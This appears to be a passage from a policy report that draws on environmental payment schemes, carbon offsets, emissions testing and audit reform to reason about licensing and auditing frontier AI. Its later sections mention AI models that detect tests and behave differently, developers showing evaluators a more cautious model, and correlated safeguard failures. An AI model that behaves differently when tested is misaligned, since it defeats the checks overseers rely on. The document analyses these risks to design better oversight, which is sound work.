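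Plants are convenient because they stay in one place and farmers can learn to recognise them. But choosing species for convenience also determines what the scheme protects. *An analysis of the empirical evidence on payment for results agri-environment schemes* (Nthambi, Dallimer and Hanley) reviewed 30 studies and found that designers look for species that are numerous in the habitat and easy to identify. This makes it hard to include rare or threatened species, which may most need the money.

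Whether plants are a good guide to other wildlife depends on how intensively people farm the land. Elmiger and colleagues cite research on grassland in which the number of plant species indicated the diversity of other groups where farming was light, but not where it was intensive and some groups of insects were a better guide. A government that tested its plant list on traditional meadows and then extended it to ordinary farmland could therefore pay for plants without knowing whether other wildlife had benefited. This is a version of the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which a measure stops being a reliable guide outside the range where someone checked it.

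Cost is another reason to settle for a proxy. In *Rewarding Farm-level Environmental Outcomes*, Lampkin and Sanders (2026) narrowed 556 indicators from existing farm assessment tools to 14, a mix of actions and results. They ruled out direct sampling because of its cost, and most of the indicators they kept use data that farm administrators already hold. In practice, actions and results often differ only in how many steps separate them from the outcome.

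### Forest cover in Costa Rica

Forests covered half of Costa Rica in 1950 and a quarter by 1995. As part of its response, the government began one of the first national programmes of payments for ecosystem services in 1997. It pays landowners for four services: storing greenhouse gases, protecting water, conserving biodiversity and preserving scenery. The five-year contracts specify how owners will use their land rather than how much water or wildlife it must yield, so forest serves as a proxy for all four services.

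By 2023 the programme had signed 21,022 contracts covering 1.46 million hectares and had paid out $675 million. Since 2024 its rates have varied more finely with the services the land provides. According to the OECD, it pays a basic rate of about $40 per hectare a year, about $70 for land that offers either water protection or extra biodiversity benefits, and about $100 for land that offers both. The higher rates direct more money to valuable land, but payment still does not depend on what happens to the water or the animals afterwards.

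Satellite images show that forest cover has grown, so the proxy has clearly improved. The payments' contribution is harder to determine because Costa Rica also banned deforestation and enlarged its protected areas, and the OECD credits all three measures. It also finds that the programme has helped to restore degraded land but has done less to prevent clearing. This would be expected if the ban already deterred many owners from felling trees, because paying people to obey a law that most would obey anyway protects little extra forest.

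Evidence on wildlife came much later. For a 2026 study, Giacomo Delgado and colleagues placed sound recorders at 119 sites on the Nicoya Peninsula and collected more than 16,000 hours of audio, according to Mongabay's *Listening to forests reveals signs of recovery beyond tree cover* (2026). They compared naturally regrown forests in the programme with protected forests, timber plantations and pastures. The regrown forests had strong peaks of sound at dawn and dusk, as healthy forests do, and sounded 1.4 times as similar to protected forests as to pastures. Plantations had recovered less, and Delgado described some as almost eerily quiet. Yet plantations and regrown forests both count as forest cover, and the programme pays for commercial reforestation as well as natural regrowth.

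This is good evidence that animals have returned to the regrown forests, although recordings are also a proxy and miss silent animals. It is weaker evidence that the payments brought them back. Laura Villalobos, an economist who did not take part in the research, told Mongabay that the study cannot show what the same land would have sounded like without the payments. Some of the forests had also been regrowing for as long as 42 years, so they must have started more than a decade before the programme existed.

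The programme still lacks specific indicators of biodiversity and forest condition, according to Barrantes-Madrigal, Retamosa-Izaguirre and colleagues (2024), who tested acoustic monitoring on private farms elsewhere in the country. Its funding is also uncertain because more than 90 percent of the budget comes from a tax on fossil fuels, which will raise less as Costa Rica cuts its emissions. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica study finds biodiversity returning to restored forests* (2026) reports that the money already falls short of demand, and warns that owners may be less willing to keep their forests if payments fall behind what they could otherwise earn from the land.

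### A randomised trial in Uganda

A trial in western Uganda provides much stronger evidence that payments can change what owners do. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) studied 121 villages, 60 of them chosen by public lottery for a two-year programme. Forest owners in those 60 villages could earn about $28 per hectare each year for not clearing trees. Monitors from a local conservation group made spot checks. The payment was action-based, but the researchers measured its effect independently, using satellite images detailed enough to show individual trees.

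Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 percent in the others. Because a lottery decided which villages took part, the payments are the most plausible explanation for the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The programme saved an estimated average of 5.5 hectares of tree cover per village, but the standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 0.3 to 10.7 hectares.

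Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled, mostly because others had not heard of the programme or did not understand it. The number who enrolled mattered less than which owners they were. Without the programme, those who joined would have been no less likely to clear their forest than those who stayed out. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the same number had joined, but all had been the owners least inclined to fell trees, the programme would have saved no forest. Monitors would still have recorded excellent compliance, and the owners would still have been paid. A payer that checks only whether recipients meet a condition cannot distinguish that hypothetical programme from the real one.

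The researchers also checked whether owners had moved their felling elsewhere. The images covered whole villages, so they included trees that people cut on a neighbour's land. They found no sign of extra felling in government reserves or in the villages without payments. According to the household survey, owners who received the offer kept other people from gathering firewood on their land, a harm that the images could not show. Those people were probably poorer than the owners.

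Tree cover was still only a proxy for the main goal of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The researchers multiplied the area saved by the average carbon content of the local forest, 153.5 tonnes per hectare, and converted the result into carbon dioxide. This step is fairly safe, because felled trees release most of their carbon when they burn or rot. It is less certain that the savings lasted, because the last images were taken before the programme ended, while owners still had a reason to protect their trees, and the researchers had no data on what happened afterwards.

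| Assumption about owners after the payments stop | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|
| They immediately fell all the trees they had spared | 0.8 |
| They fell trees faster than usual and catch up within four years | 2.4 |
| They return to their usual rate and never catch up | 14.8 |

The paper's main estimate is 2.4, but the programme's value could range from a small loss to an enormous gain, depending on behaviour that nobody observed. The forests also shelter endangered chimpanzees, and the trial did not count them.

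### England's comparison of results with actions

Unlike the two forest programmes, an English pilot compared paying for actions with paying for results. It ran between 2016 and 2018 on 34 farms in Norfolk, Suffolk and North Yorkshire. Farmers could manage their plots as they liked. They scored the plots themselves, an expert checked the scores, and payment rose in steps with the score. Arable plots with a low enough score earned nothing. *Pilot Results-Based Payment Approaches for Agri-environment schemes* (Chaplin, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) compares these plots with control sites, including plots in the conventional scheme, which paid a fixed rate for prescribed actions. The maximum payments below come from Farmers Weekly's *Payment by results*.

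| Aim | What the score measured | Maximum payment per hectare | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for birds in winter | Number of listed seed-bearing plants | £842 | 43% higher than on control plots |
| Food for pollinators | Number of listed flowering plants and, later, the area they covered | £705 | 15% higher than on control plots |
| Species-rich hay meadows | Presence of desirable and undesirable plants | £371 | Up 24% in two years |
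| Breeding places for wading birds | Features of the habitat, such as vegetation height and wet ground | £174 | Down 13%, against 17% on control sites |

The pilot changed how farmers worked. Those with grassland each adopted about four new practices, such as using less fertiliser or sowing wildflowers. The pilot sites showed statistically significant differences from the control sites for winter bird food and hay meadows, but not for the other two aims.

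These figures probably overstate the advantage of paying for results. The researchers judged both groups by the score, but only one group had a financial reason to raise it. Farmers in the conventional scheme earned the same whether they grew three of the listed plants or eight. The farmers in the pilot had also volunteered and received extensive advice and training, so enthusiasm or good teaching may explain part of their success.

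Payments for winter bird food and for pollinators were also about 20 percent higher on average than on the control plots. The score per pound the government spent was about 19 percent higher for winter bird food and about 4 percent lower for pollinators.

The hay meadow score measured plant diversity directly, so a better score meant a real improvement in at least part of the outcome. The other three scores were proxies for animals. Chaplin and colleagues say that only a full survey of birds and their chicks could show whether the farmers' work had helped wading birds. On the winter plots, farmers grew plenty of seed, as the score encouraged, but some plots became so tall and dense that birds might have struggled to feed in them. This happened without any cheating or scoring mistakes, because the designers had assumed that more seed meant more food and had not considered whether birds could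 reach it.

### Habitat scores in the Burren

The Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland, is known for its orchids and gentians, but scrub takes over if farmers graze it too lightly. From 2010 to 2022 the government paid farmers there according to the condition of their fields. Assessors used a checklist to score each field of species-rich grassland from 1 to 10 every year, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *The Burren where cowman is king*. A presentation on the European Commission's website lists what they looked for, including the level of grazing, bare soil, weeds, young scrub and the condition of natural water sources.

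Payments ranged from €8 to €180 per hectare, depending on the score and the size of the farm. According to the Burren Programme, a field that scored 5 earned money only in its first two years, so farmers could not keep collecting payments for mediocre land. The programme also paid part of the cost of work that would help farmers raise their scores: 75 percent for clearing scrub, 50 percent for water troughs and 25 percent for access tracks. It was therefore a hybrid of the two designs, with separate payments for actions and results.

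AECOM's *Evaluation of the Burren Programme* (2020), a consultants' report for Ireland's agriculture department, covers 328 farms with about 23,000 hectares. It reports that farmers had received €9.4 million in direct payments since 2010. The average results-based payment in 2019 was €2,613. On 147 farms that took part throughout, the average score rose from 6.61 in 2010 to 7.43 in 2019. The programme's former manager told Agriland that the average for all participants had reached 7.8 by 2022.

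The long, steady rise is encouraging and is unlikely to be due to a few good summers. But these averages track participants over time without comparing them with similar farms outside the programme, and farmers may also have learned which details raise a score. The score is also closer to a measure of actions than the programme's reputation suggests, since the OECD describes it as a combination of management practices and landscape characteristics. A field can score well because the farmer grazes it properly and keeps out the scrub, even if the orchids do not recover. Paying for good grazing is sensible if it reliably produces orchids, but the rise in scores cannot show that it does.

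Ireland has since made results-based payment part of its national farm scheme, ACRES. More than 1,000 farmers in the Burren and the nearby Aran Islands had joined by November 2023, compared with just over 300 in the earlier Burren Programme, and the government expected to assess 40,000 hectares instead of 11,000, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament. The larger scheme may not match the earlier results because, as the Burren Programme's former manager told Agriland, farmers most liked the help they could get from its local office.

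### Who pays when the weather is bad

An action-based scheme pays a farmer who does the agreed work even if a drought kills the flowers, while a result-based scheme may leave the farmer to bear the cost of the work. Suppose the work costs £200 per hectare. An action-based scheme pays £260, for a guaranteed profit of £60. A result-based scheme pays £400, but nothing in the three years out of ten when bad weather spoils the result. Its average profit is £80, but the farmer loses £200 in a bad year, so many farmers would reasonably choose the guaranteed £60.

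Some results depend on other people as well as the weather. Birds fly between farms, so one landowner can do everything right and still see few of them. If the government pays a group of landowners for the birds on all their land, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. For example, if ten farmers share a payment equally and one of them spends £1,000 on work that raises it by £2,000, that farmer gets back only £200. Irish hill farmers face a milder version of this on commonages, where several farmers have the right to graze the same land. Under ACRES, a commonage must score at least 4 out of 10 to earn a payment, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *Commonage scores reflect farmers commitment to habitats*. Overgrazing by one farmer can therefore reduce what the others receive.

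Nthambi and colleagues point out that nitrate can take a long time to move from a field to a stream, so this year's reading may reflect what the farmer, or a previous owner, did long ago. Farmers also have to learn how to measure their results and find time to do it, often in the busiest season.

The European Commission's *Assessment of result-based interventions* (2024) cites studies in which farmers showed relatively little enthusiasm for result-based payments. Part of the reason seems to be that farmers fear earning nothing, even where that is unlikely. Farmers in the English pilot worried about this from the start, although none of the arable plots came close to a zero payment in the very dry summer of 2018. *Making results-based payments work across Europe* (Prager, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports that England later added a minimum management contract to reduce the risk. But in Flanders,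 more farmers have chosen the result-based version of a grassland scheme than the purely action-based measures, so a well-designed scheme can overcome their reluctance.

Nthambi and colleagues found that farmers are more likely to take part when their fields already contain more than the minimum number of species required for payment. These farmers take little risk, but the government may be paying for flowers that would have grown anyway. A cautious farmer with a species-poor field, where payment could achieve the most, has the strongest reason to stay out. Paying for results therefore does not solve the problem of additionality and can make it worse.

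### Where each design does better

The OECD concludes that result-based payments tend to be more cost-effective when a suitable indicator exists. A suitable indicator represents the environmental problem, responds mainly to what the farmer does, and is easy for the farmer to observe. Grassland plants meet these criteria fairly well. Several studies suggest that result-based payments are better suited to maintaining habitats already in good condition. Where results cost too much to monitor or depend largely on the weather, paying for actions may be better.

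European governments have been cautious about paying farmers for results. The European Commission counted 14 result-based measures in nine of the national farm plans for 2023 to 2027, and action-based payment remained the main design in every member state. Most experience with result-based payment has been in biodiversity, while payments for soil health, stored carbon and lower emissions were still at an early stage.

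Both organisations see promise in hybrid schemes, which pay a guaranteed amount for actions and more for results. For the farmer in the earlier example, a guaranteed £150 would cut the loss in a bad year from £200 to £50.

The four schemes provide much stronger evidence that payment can change an indicator than that it improves the outcome. In Uganda, randomisation makes it likely that the payments saved trees. In England, farmers raised the scores that determined their pay. Neither study measured the wildlife that the payments were mainly meant to help. The Costa Rican recordings come closest, but they include no comparison with similar land that received no payments. The schemes may still have done good, since trees store carbon and many animals need forests. But a payer that wants to know whether its proxy works has to pay for a separate check on the outcome. Chaplin and colleagues recommend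 testing each proxy thoroughly in the field before using it, then continuing to compare scores with more detailed surveys.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

An AI regulator could not follow the second half of that advice, because nobody can count averted catastrophes. Counting birds is expensive, but an ecologist with enough time can do it, and can return to the same field the next year to check whether the score still means what it did. The English researchers found the problem with the overgrown seed plots because someone could stand in one and see that a bird would have trouble feeding. An AI safety test could have a similar flaw for years without anybody noticing.

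There are also too few AI developers for a convincing trial. In Uganda, there were enough villages to pay some, leave out others and attribute the difference to the payments. If a government randomly chose three of six developers to pay, there would be only 20 possible groups of three. Even if the payments had no effect, the three paid developers would all do better than the other three one time in 20 by chance. The developers would also watch one another closely, so paying one could change how its rivals behaved.

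The amounts of money also differ greatly. The average Ugandan owner had about two hectares of forest and could earn $56 a year, somewhat more than typical landowners gave up by not selling timber. Compensating a frontier developer for delaying a model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test. Farmers can misidentify plants or choose a flattering part of the field to inspect, but the plants growing there do not change when an assessor arrives.

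Mistakes in farm schemes are also usually reversible, although an old forest takes generations to replace and an extinct species does not return. A farmer who loses the flowers in a dry summer can sow again, and a government that picks a bad indicator can change the scorecard before the next season. But if a regulator used a bad indicator to approve a dangerous model and the developer published its weights, correcting the indicator would not undo the release.

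## When environmental proxies failed: carbon credits, water quality and emissions tests

The Ugandan payments probably saved trees, although nobody counted the chimpanzees. Other environmental programmes have rewarded a proxy that improved while the outcome stayed the same or got worse. In *Creating markets to pay for public good offer promise, peril* (2011), Ann Kinzig and six other environmental scientists warned that a bad payment mechanism can be worse than none. They pointed to farm subsidies that encouraged farmers to overuse fertiliser, which contributed to dead zones in the oceans. Someone designing an AI licence needs to know why such proxies failed, because the causes differ and require different remedies.

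### Making waste in order to destroy it

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. The Kyoto Protocol treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could burn the gas, earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and sell the credits to polluters in richer countries. The scheme aimed to reduce emissions and used the amount of gas destroyed as a proxy.

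Once a factory had an incinerator, burning a tonne of HFC-23 cost about $117 and earned $81,900 in credits. These figures are based on *Approaches for AM0001*, a 2011 note by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the scheme's technical advisers, which used a credit price of $7 and a running cost of about 1 cent per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Officials saw early on that factories might make extra waste, so they set two limits, which the panel describes in its *Note on AM0001*. A factory could claim credits only up to its highest yearly output of HCFC-22 between 2000 and 2004. The waste it claimed for could not exceed 3 percent of that output, or its own lowest yearly waste rate in the same period if that was lower.

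Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to check whether they achieved real reductions. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and the scheme's rules seemed to determine how much HCFC-22 they made. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to change the rules, reports that eleven projects kept their waste rate at or just above the level that earned the most credits, although most factories' rates had varied much more before the scheme. It also describes one factory that made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

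Another factory reached its limit early and ran for five months unable to earn credits. Its waste rate over those months averaged 1.1 percent, compared with 1.64 percent in its best year before the scheme. For every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, that difference is 5.4 tonnes of HFC-23, worth about $440,000 at $7 a credit.

Only two factories had a whole reporting period without credits, so the most direct comparison rests on little data. The panel also notes that waste rates vary with a factory's workload and the age of its catalyst. But producing HFC-23 wastes fluorine that a factory has paid for, so factories normally have a reason to make less of it. It is very unlikely that so many of them settled just above the limit by chance.

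Similar behaviour appeared in Russia, under a separate Kyoto scheme with weaker international oversight. At one plant, waste SF6, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2 percent of useful output before the credits to 16.9 percent afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three Russian projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and increased gas production. Schneider estimated the number of extra credits at 28 to 33 million.

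It is less clear whether the CDM payments raised total emissions. In a discussion paper, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) compared the unearned credits with reductions that earned no credit. Some factories may have destroyed gas they could not claim for, because the limits stayed fixed while the industry was expected to grow. Munnings and colleagues find it likely that the two nearly cancelled out across 12 projects in China and Mexico. Their result depends on what the factories would have emitted without the scheme, and their scenarios for developing countries between 2002 and 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23. The evidence that factories responded to the credits is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the net effect.

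Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010. The panel later recommended crediting waste only up to 1.0 percent of output, or 1.2 percent if a factory also burned enough gas from production lines that could not earn credits. The European Union barred its companies from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013.

Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, doubts that a lower limit would solve the problem. In his model, a developer builds a polluting plant that would be unprofitable without credits. Once the plant is running, it will release its gas unless somebody pays to destroy it, so a regulator that cares about the climate will pay. The developer knows this and ignores any threat to refuse. The CDM excluded new HCFC-22 factories, but the owner of an old one could exploit the same weakness. China threatened to release all its HFC-23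 if Europe did not lift its ban, according to PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*, which carries the views of campaigners against the payments.

Calel suggests paying directly for HFC-23 destruction through an international fund if regulators cannot make refusal credible. Governments have since turned to a legal duty under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. China and India had reported large cuts, but atmospheric measurements published in *Nature Communications* in 2020 showed record emissions in 2018. Even without the credits, reported cuts still need to be checked against atmospheric measurements.

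### Choosing forests that beat the average

California limits emissions from most of its economy, but lets polluters meet part of their obligations by buying credits from forest owners. An oil refinery can emit an extra tonne if an owner somewhere in the United States stores an extra tonne in trees. The state wants forests to hold more carbon than they would without the payment, but it mostly rewards forests that already hold more than a regional average.

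A forest owner who joins California's carbon offset program must predict how much carbon the forest would hold, on average, over the next 100 years without the credits. The owner immediately receives credits for any carbon the forest now holds above that figure. To prevent owners from claiming that they would have cut down everything, the rules set the regional average for similar forest as the minimum prediction. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found that 89 percent of projects made predictions within 5 percent of the minimum. The regional average therefore largely determined how many credits they received.

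Some of these averages combine very different forests. In the Southern Cascades, conifer forests in the wetter western part, where projects cluster, hold about 150.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, while forests in two drier areas hold 120.6 and 100.6. The state's average for the whole region was 121.8. An ordinary western forest would therefore be 28.7 tonnes per acre above average on the day it joined. Before any deductions, 10,000 acres of it would earn 287,000 credits without any extra trees, worth about $3.9 million at the price Badgley and colleagues use.

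Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits for 65 projects by comparing each project with forests containing similar tree species. They estimated that 30.0 million of the projects' 102.1 million credits, or 29.4 percent, were excess, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. A project in New Mexico had enrolled its Douglas fir and ponderosa pine under a category for sparser woodland, whose average carbon level California had set at zero. The project received 4.4 million credits, although its forest held less carbon than comparable forests.

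A few projects received too few credits. The estimate of total excess credits may still be too low, because it assumes that owners would otherwise have cut their forests down to a correctly calculated average. An owner who never intended to harvest much would deserve even fewer credits. These errors could occur without anyone falsifying a measurement, and verifiers could confirm the measurements of every tree without noticing them.

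Finer averages would reduce the problem, but they leave fewer sample plots for each comparison. California had already awarded more than 9.5 million credits using an Alaskan average based on only 79 plots. A 2025 law that extended the carbon market to 2045 requires the state to withdraw an emissions allowance for each credit that a polluter uses. Excess credits should then no longer raise total permitted emissions, though owners can still receive money for doing nothing new.

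### Credit measured against a forecast

Projects to prevent tropical deforestation have a harder measurement problem than California's. Buyers want to pay for protecting forest that would otherwise have been cleared. Satellites can show how much forest remains, but not how much would have remained without the project, so buyers pay for the difference between forecast and actual clearing.

Suppose the forecast is that people would clear 1,000 hectares without the project, and they clear 400. The project claims to have saved 600. If similar unprotected forest nearby lost the equivalent of 450 hectares, the project saved only about 50, and the other 550 are credited because the forecast was too high. Project developers traditionally had considerable freedom to choose the past period and comparison area used for the forecast. Choosing a period or area with rapid clearing raised the forecast and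 produced more credits, even if the project protected no more forest.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 offset projects in six countries. It compared each project with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the project area before the project began. Later deforestation in the control was used to estimate how much forest would have been lost without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough public information, the study's estimates implied that only about 5.4 million of 89 million expected credits represented real reductions.

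Verra, which runs the largest registry of such credits, rejected the findings. So did a group of scientists led by Edward Mitchard, whose company maps forests for carbon projects. They argued that the control areas did not face the same threats as the projects, and that the global satellite data were unreliable in some kinds of forest. These objections are serious. For example, a project that protects a forest beside a new road will look useless if its control area is remote. West and colleagues' method still has an advantage over the developers' forecasts, because it uses clearing that took place during the project, and the person who chooses the control areas is not paid more when those areas lose trees. Jones and Lewis (2023), in *Forest carbon offsets are failing*, a commentary in *Science*, agreed that projects had overestimated their reductions, but the exact percentage is much less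 certain.

In November 2023 Verra published a method that takes most of the forecasting away from individual developers and allocates expected deforestation across a region according to risk. Projects can no longer choose their own comparison areas. The regional forecast can still be wrong, and a developer who knows the land better than the mapmakers can look for forest whose risk the map overstates. The reform could therefore replace inflated baselines with the selection problem California had.

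### Practices that looked better in the model than in the water

The Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, receives nitrogen and phosphorus from farms, towns and sewage works across several states. These nutrients feed algae, whose decay deprives fish and crabs of oxygen. Officials wanted cleaner water, but much of their accounting relied on a computer model that used the practices states recorded, such as planting trees beside streams, to estimate pollution.

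*Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2023), by the restoration programme's scientific advisers (STAC), reports a modelled fall of 15 percent in nitrogen and 29 percent in phosphorus from urban and agricultural runoff between 1985 and 2021. The advisers attribute 97 percent of all nutrient reductions so far to better sewage treatment and cleaner air, so even by the model's estimates, the programmes for farms and towns had contributed little. In a briefing, STAC concluded that the reductions had improved water quality less than expected, and that fully meeting the standards was distant and unlikely, especially in deep water. The programme estimates that the share of the Bay meeting the standards rose from about 27 percent in the mid-1980s to 42 percent in 2015–17, then fell to about 30 percent by 2020–22.

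Several things could explain the gap. The model may overestimate what the practices achieve, or farmers may not maintain them. Warmer water also holds less oxygen. Nutrients can spend decades in groundwater, so part of the gap may be delay, but the monitoring data alone cannot show how much. Until the cause is known, a payer that relies on the model will keep rewarding practices at their assumed value.

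A state can also report more progress when officials change the calculation. Virginia's *FY 2023 Chesapeake Bay and Virginia Waters Clean-Up Plan* reports that the state's modelled phosphorus reductions could reach about 100 percent of the federal target after an adjustment for limits on phosphorus in lawn fertiliser. The adjustment is defensible because the limits were real and may well have helped. But it is still a change to an estimate, and Virginia warned that the next version of the model might produce a different result.

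In January 2024 the programme's partners adopted an indicator that combines monitored and modelled data (EPA, 2024). CBS News' *Chesapeake Bay pollution down, but water quality still short of goals* reports that nitrogen entering the Bay fell by 21.7 percent in 2023 and phosphorus by 26 percent. Rivers carry less pollution in dry years, however, so one year's fall is weak evidence about farming practices. STAC's briefing also recommended using monitoring to improve understanding rather than to enforce accountability, and concentrating on habitats most likely to recover. A presentation by the Chesapeake Bay Commission proposed prioritising places where cleaner water would most benefit wildlife. In December 2025 the partners approved a revised agreement with a target date of 2040.

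### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Approval of new cars is closer to an AI licence than any of the payment schemes, because a manufacturer cannot sell a car model that fails. Governments want cars to pollute less on the road, but for decades they tested cars mainly in laboratories, on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Because the pattern was fixed, results were comparable, but manufacturers also knew exactly what to prepare for.

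Much of the preparation for emissions tests was legal. Under the old European test, a manufacturer could use favourable tyres, start with a fully charged battery and declare a carbon dioxide figure slightly below the one it had measured. Engineers could also tune an engine to be efficient at the speeds in the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions from new European cars grew from under 10 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent by 2015. Cars became more efficient during those years, but by much less than the official figures indicated.

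Volkswagen's diesel cars contained illegal software that recognised emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and fully switched on the nitrogen oxide controls only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025.

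The European Union introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, along with road tests for nitrogen oxides. At first, new models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but regulators later lowered this allowance. New cars also record their fuel consumption. In 2024 the European Commission used these records to show that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide than their official figures, down from 40 percent.

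For plug-in hybrids, however, real emissions were about three and a half times the official figure. The official calculation assumed that drivers would charge their cars and use the electric motor far more than they did. A better laboratory test could not have revealed this error, because it depended on how people used their cars after buying them. The European Union began to apply a less generous assumption in 2025.

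### Five causes, and how they might appear in AI

Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law describe how the statistical link between a measure and a goal breaks. The table instead sorts the cases above by the action or mistaken assumption that broke the link. Its last column is inference about how each cause could arise in a possible AI scheme, and does not describe anything a developer is known to have done.

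| Cause | Clearest case | Evidence that exposed it | Possible AI counterpart (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the problem | HFC-23 | Waste rates when no credits were available | A developer paid to remove dangerous knowledge from models stops filtering it out of the training data |
| Selecting favourable cases | California's forests | Forest records sorted by tree species | A developer enrols only its accounting software in a scheme that rewards below-average misuse |
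| Inflating the baseline | Avoided deforestation | Clearing in similar unprotected forest | A developer claims credit for preventing incidents that only its own forecast predicted |
| Trusting a wrong model | Chesapeake Bay | Measurements of the water | A regulator adds up safeguards using success rates from older AI systems |
| Detecting the test | Volkswagen | Emissions on ordinary roads | A developer recognises testers' accounts and gives them a more cautious model |

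Some programmes belong in more than one row. The CDM based its limits on factories' behaviour up to 2004, although it had announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that factories increased their emissions while the CDM was setting the baseline, which would have inflated it. Legal preparation for car tests resembles choosing a favourable forest, since the manufacturer picks the conditions in which its product looks best. The figures for hybrid cars failed because officials trusted a wrong model of how drivers behave.

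Proven fraud explains only the Volkswagen case. A regulator that treats every disappointing indicator as evidence of cheating will therefore punish some honest participants and leave the bad rule in place.

The Chesapeake problem may be the easiest for an AI regulator to repeat in good faith. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and tests suggest that each stops 90 percent of attacks. A regulator who assumes they fail independently would estimate that one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the attacks that beat one safeguard also beat the others, one in ten gets through, which is 100 times the estimate. An audit of the developer's practices would find nothing wrong, because the developer has installed everything it promised.

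For the other causes, the payer can often remove the participant's control over the comparison. It can set the baseline using data from before any announcement of the scheme, require a developer to enrol all its products, and pay according to how low the danger is rather than how much it has fallen. The payer can apply these rules without observing a catastrophe that did not happen, though it would again have to define when a modified model counts as a new product.

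An AI regulator could run an inexpensive check modelled on the road tests that caught Volkswagen. It could buy access to a model anonymously, as an ordinary customer, and compare the answers with those from the official evaluation. This would expose a developer that gave testers a special version, but not a model whose answers changed whenever the questions themselves looked like a test. It also could not cover a system that only the developer's own staff used.

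## Who checks the indicators, and who pays the checker

Somebody has to go inside an AI developer to examine systems that only its staff use, or to find out whether staff follow the company's safety plan. In most industries that person is an auditor whom the company chooses and pays. The best evidence of how this arrangement affects audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

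Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, and the state has used outside audits since 1996. Plants hired their own auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that an audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors probably never took them.

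With the regulator's cooperation, they ran a trial in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the plants for money.
3. Outside experts repeated the readings from a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits.
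4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, reports in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading. The plants also cut their emissions by 28 percent, mainly because the dirtiest ones did. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audit, so changes in the auditors' reporting cannot explain the fall.

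Every plant in the new system got random assignment, the pooled fee, the rechecks and the bonus together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Gujarat extended most of these measures to the whole state in 2015, with random assignment, random rechecks, and fees that plants and auditors could not negotiate (IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*).

Such a reform might make audits more informative for an AI regulator. In the earlier example, careful developers pass an audit 80 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent. If auditors who want to keep their clients turn half of all fails into passes, a pass raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50 to 56 percent, instead of to 67 percent. If a reform removed 80 percent of these false passes, a pass would raise the probability to 64 percent, recovering most of the loss.

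The rechecks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A second team of testers could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model, and would notice if the first team had misreported a score or skipped a test. But both teams would get the same misleading score if the test measured the wrong thing or the model detected that it was being tested. Even an accurate AI test score is only a proxy for safety, unlike an accurate reading in Gujarat, which measured pollution itself.

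Random assignment is harder because there are so few auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Organisations also specialise, with Apollo looking mainly for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a simple lottery could assign a biosecurity team to test for deception. A regulator could draw lots within each specialism, although some may have only one or two qualified teams.

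### Pressure without a fee

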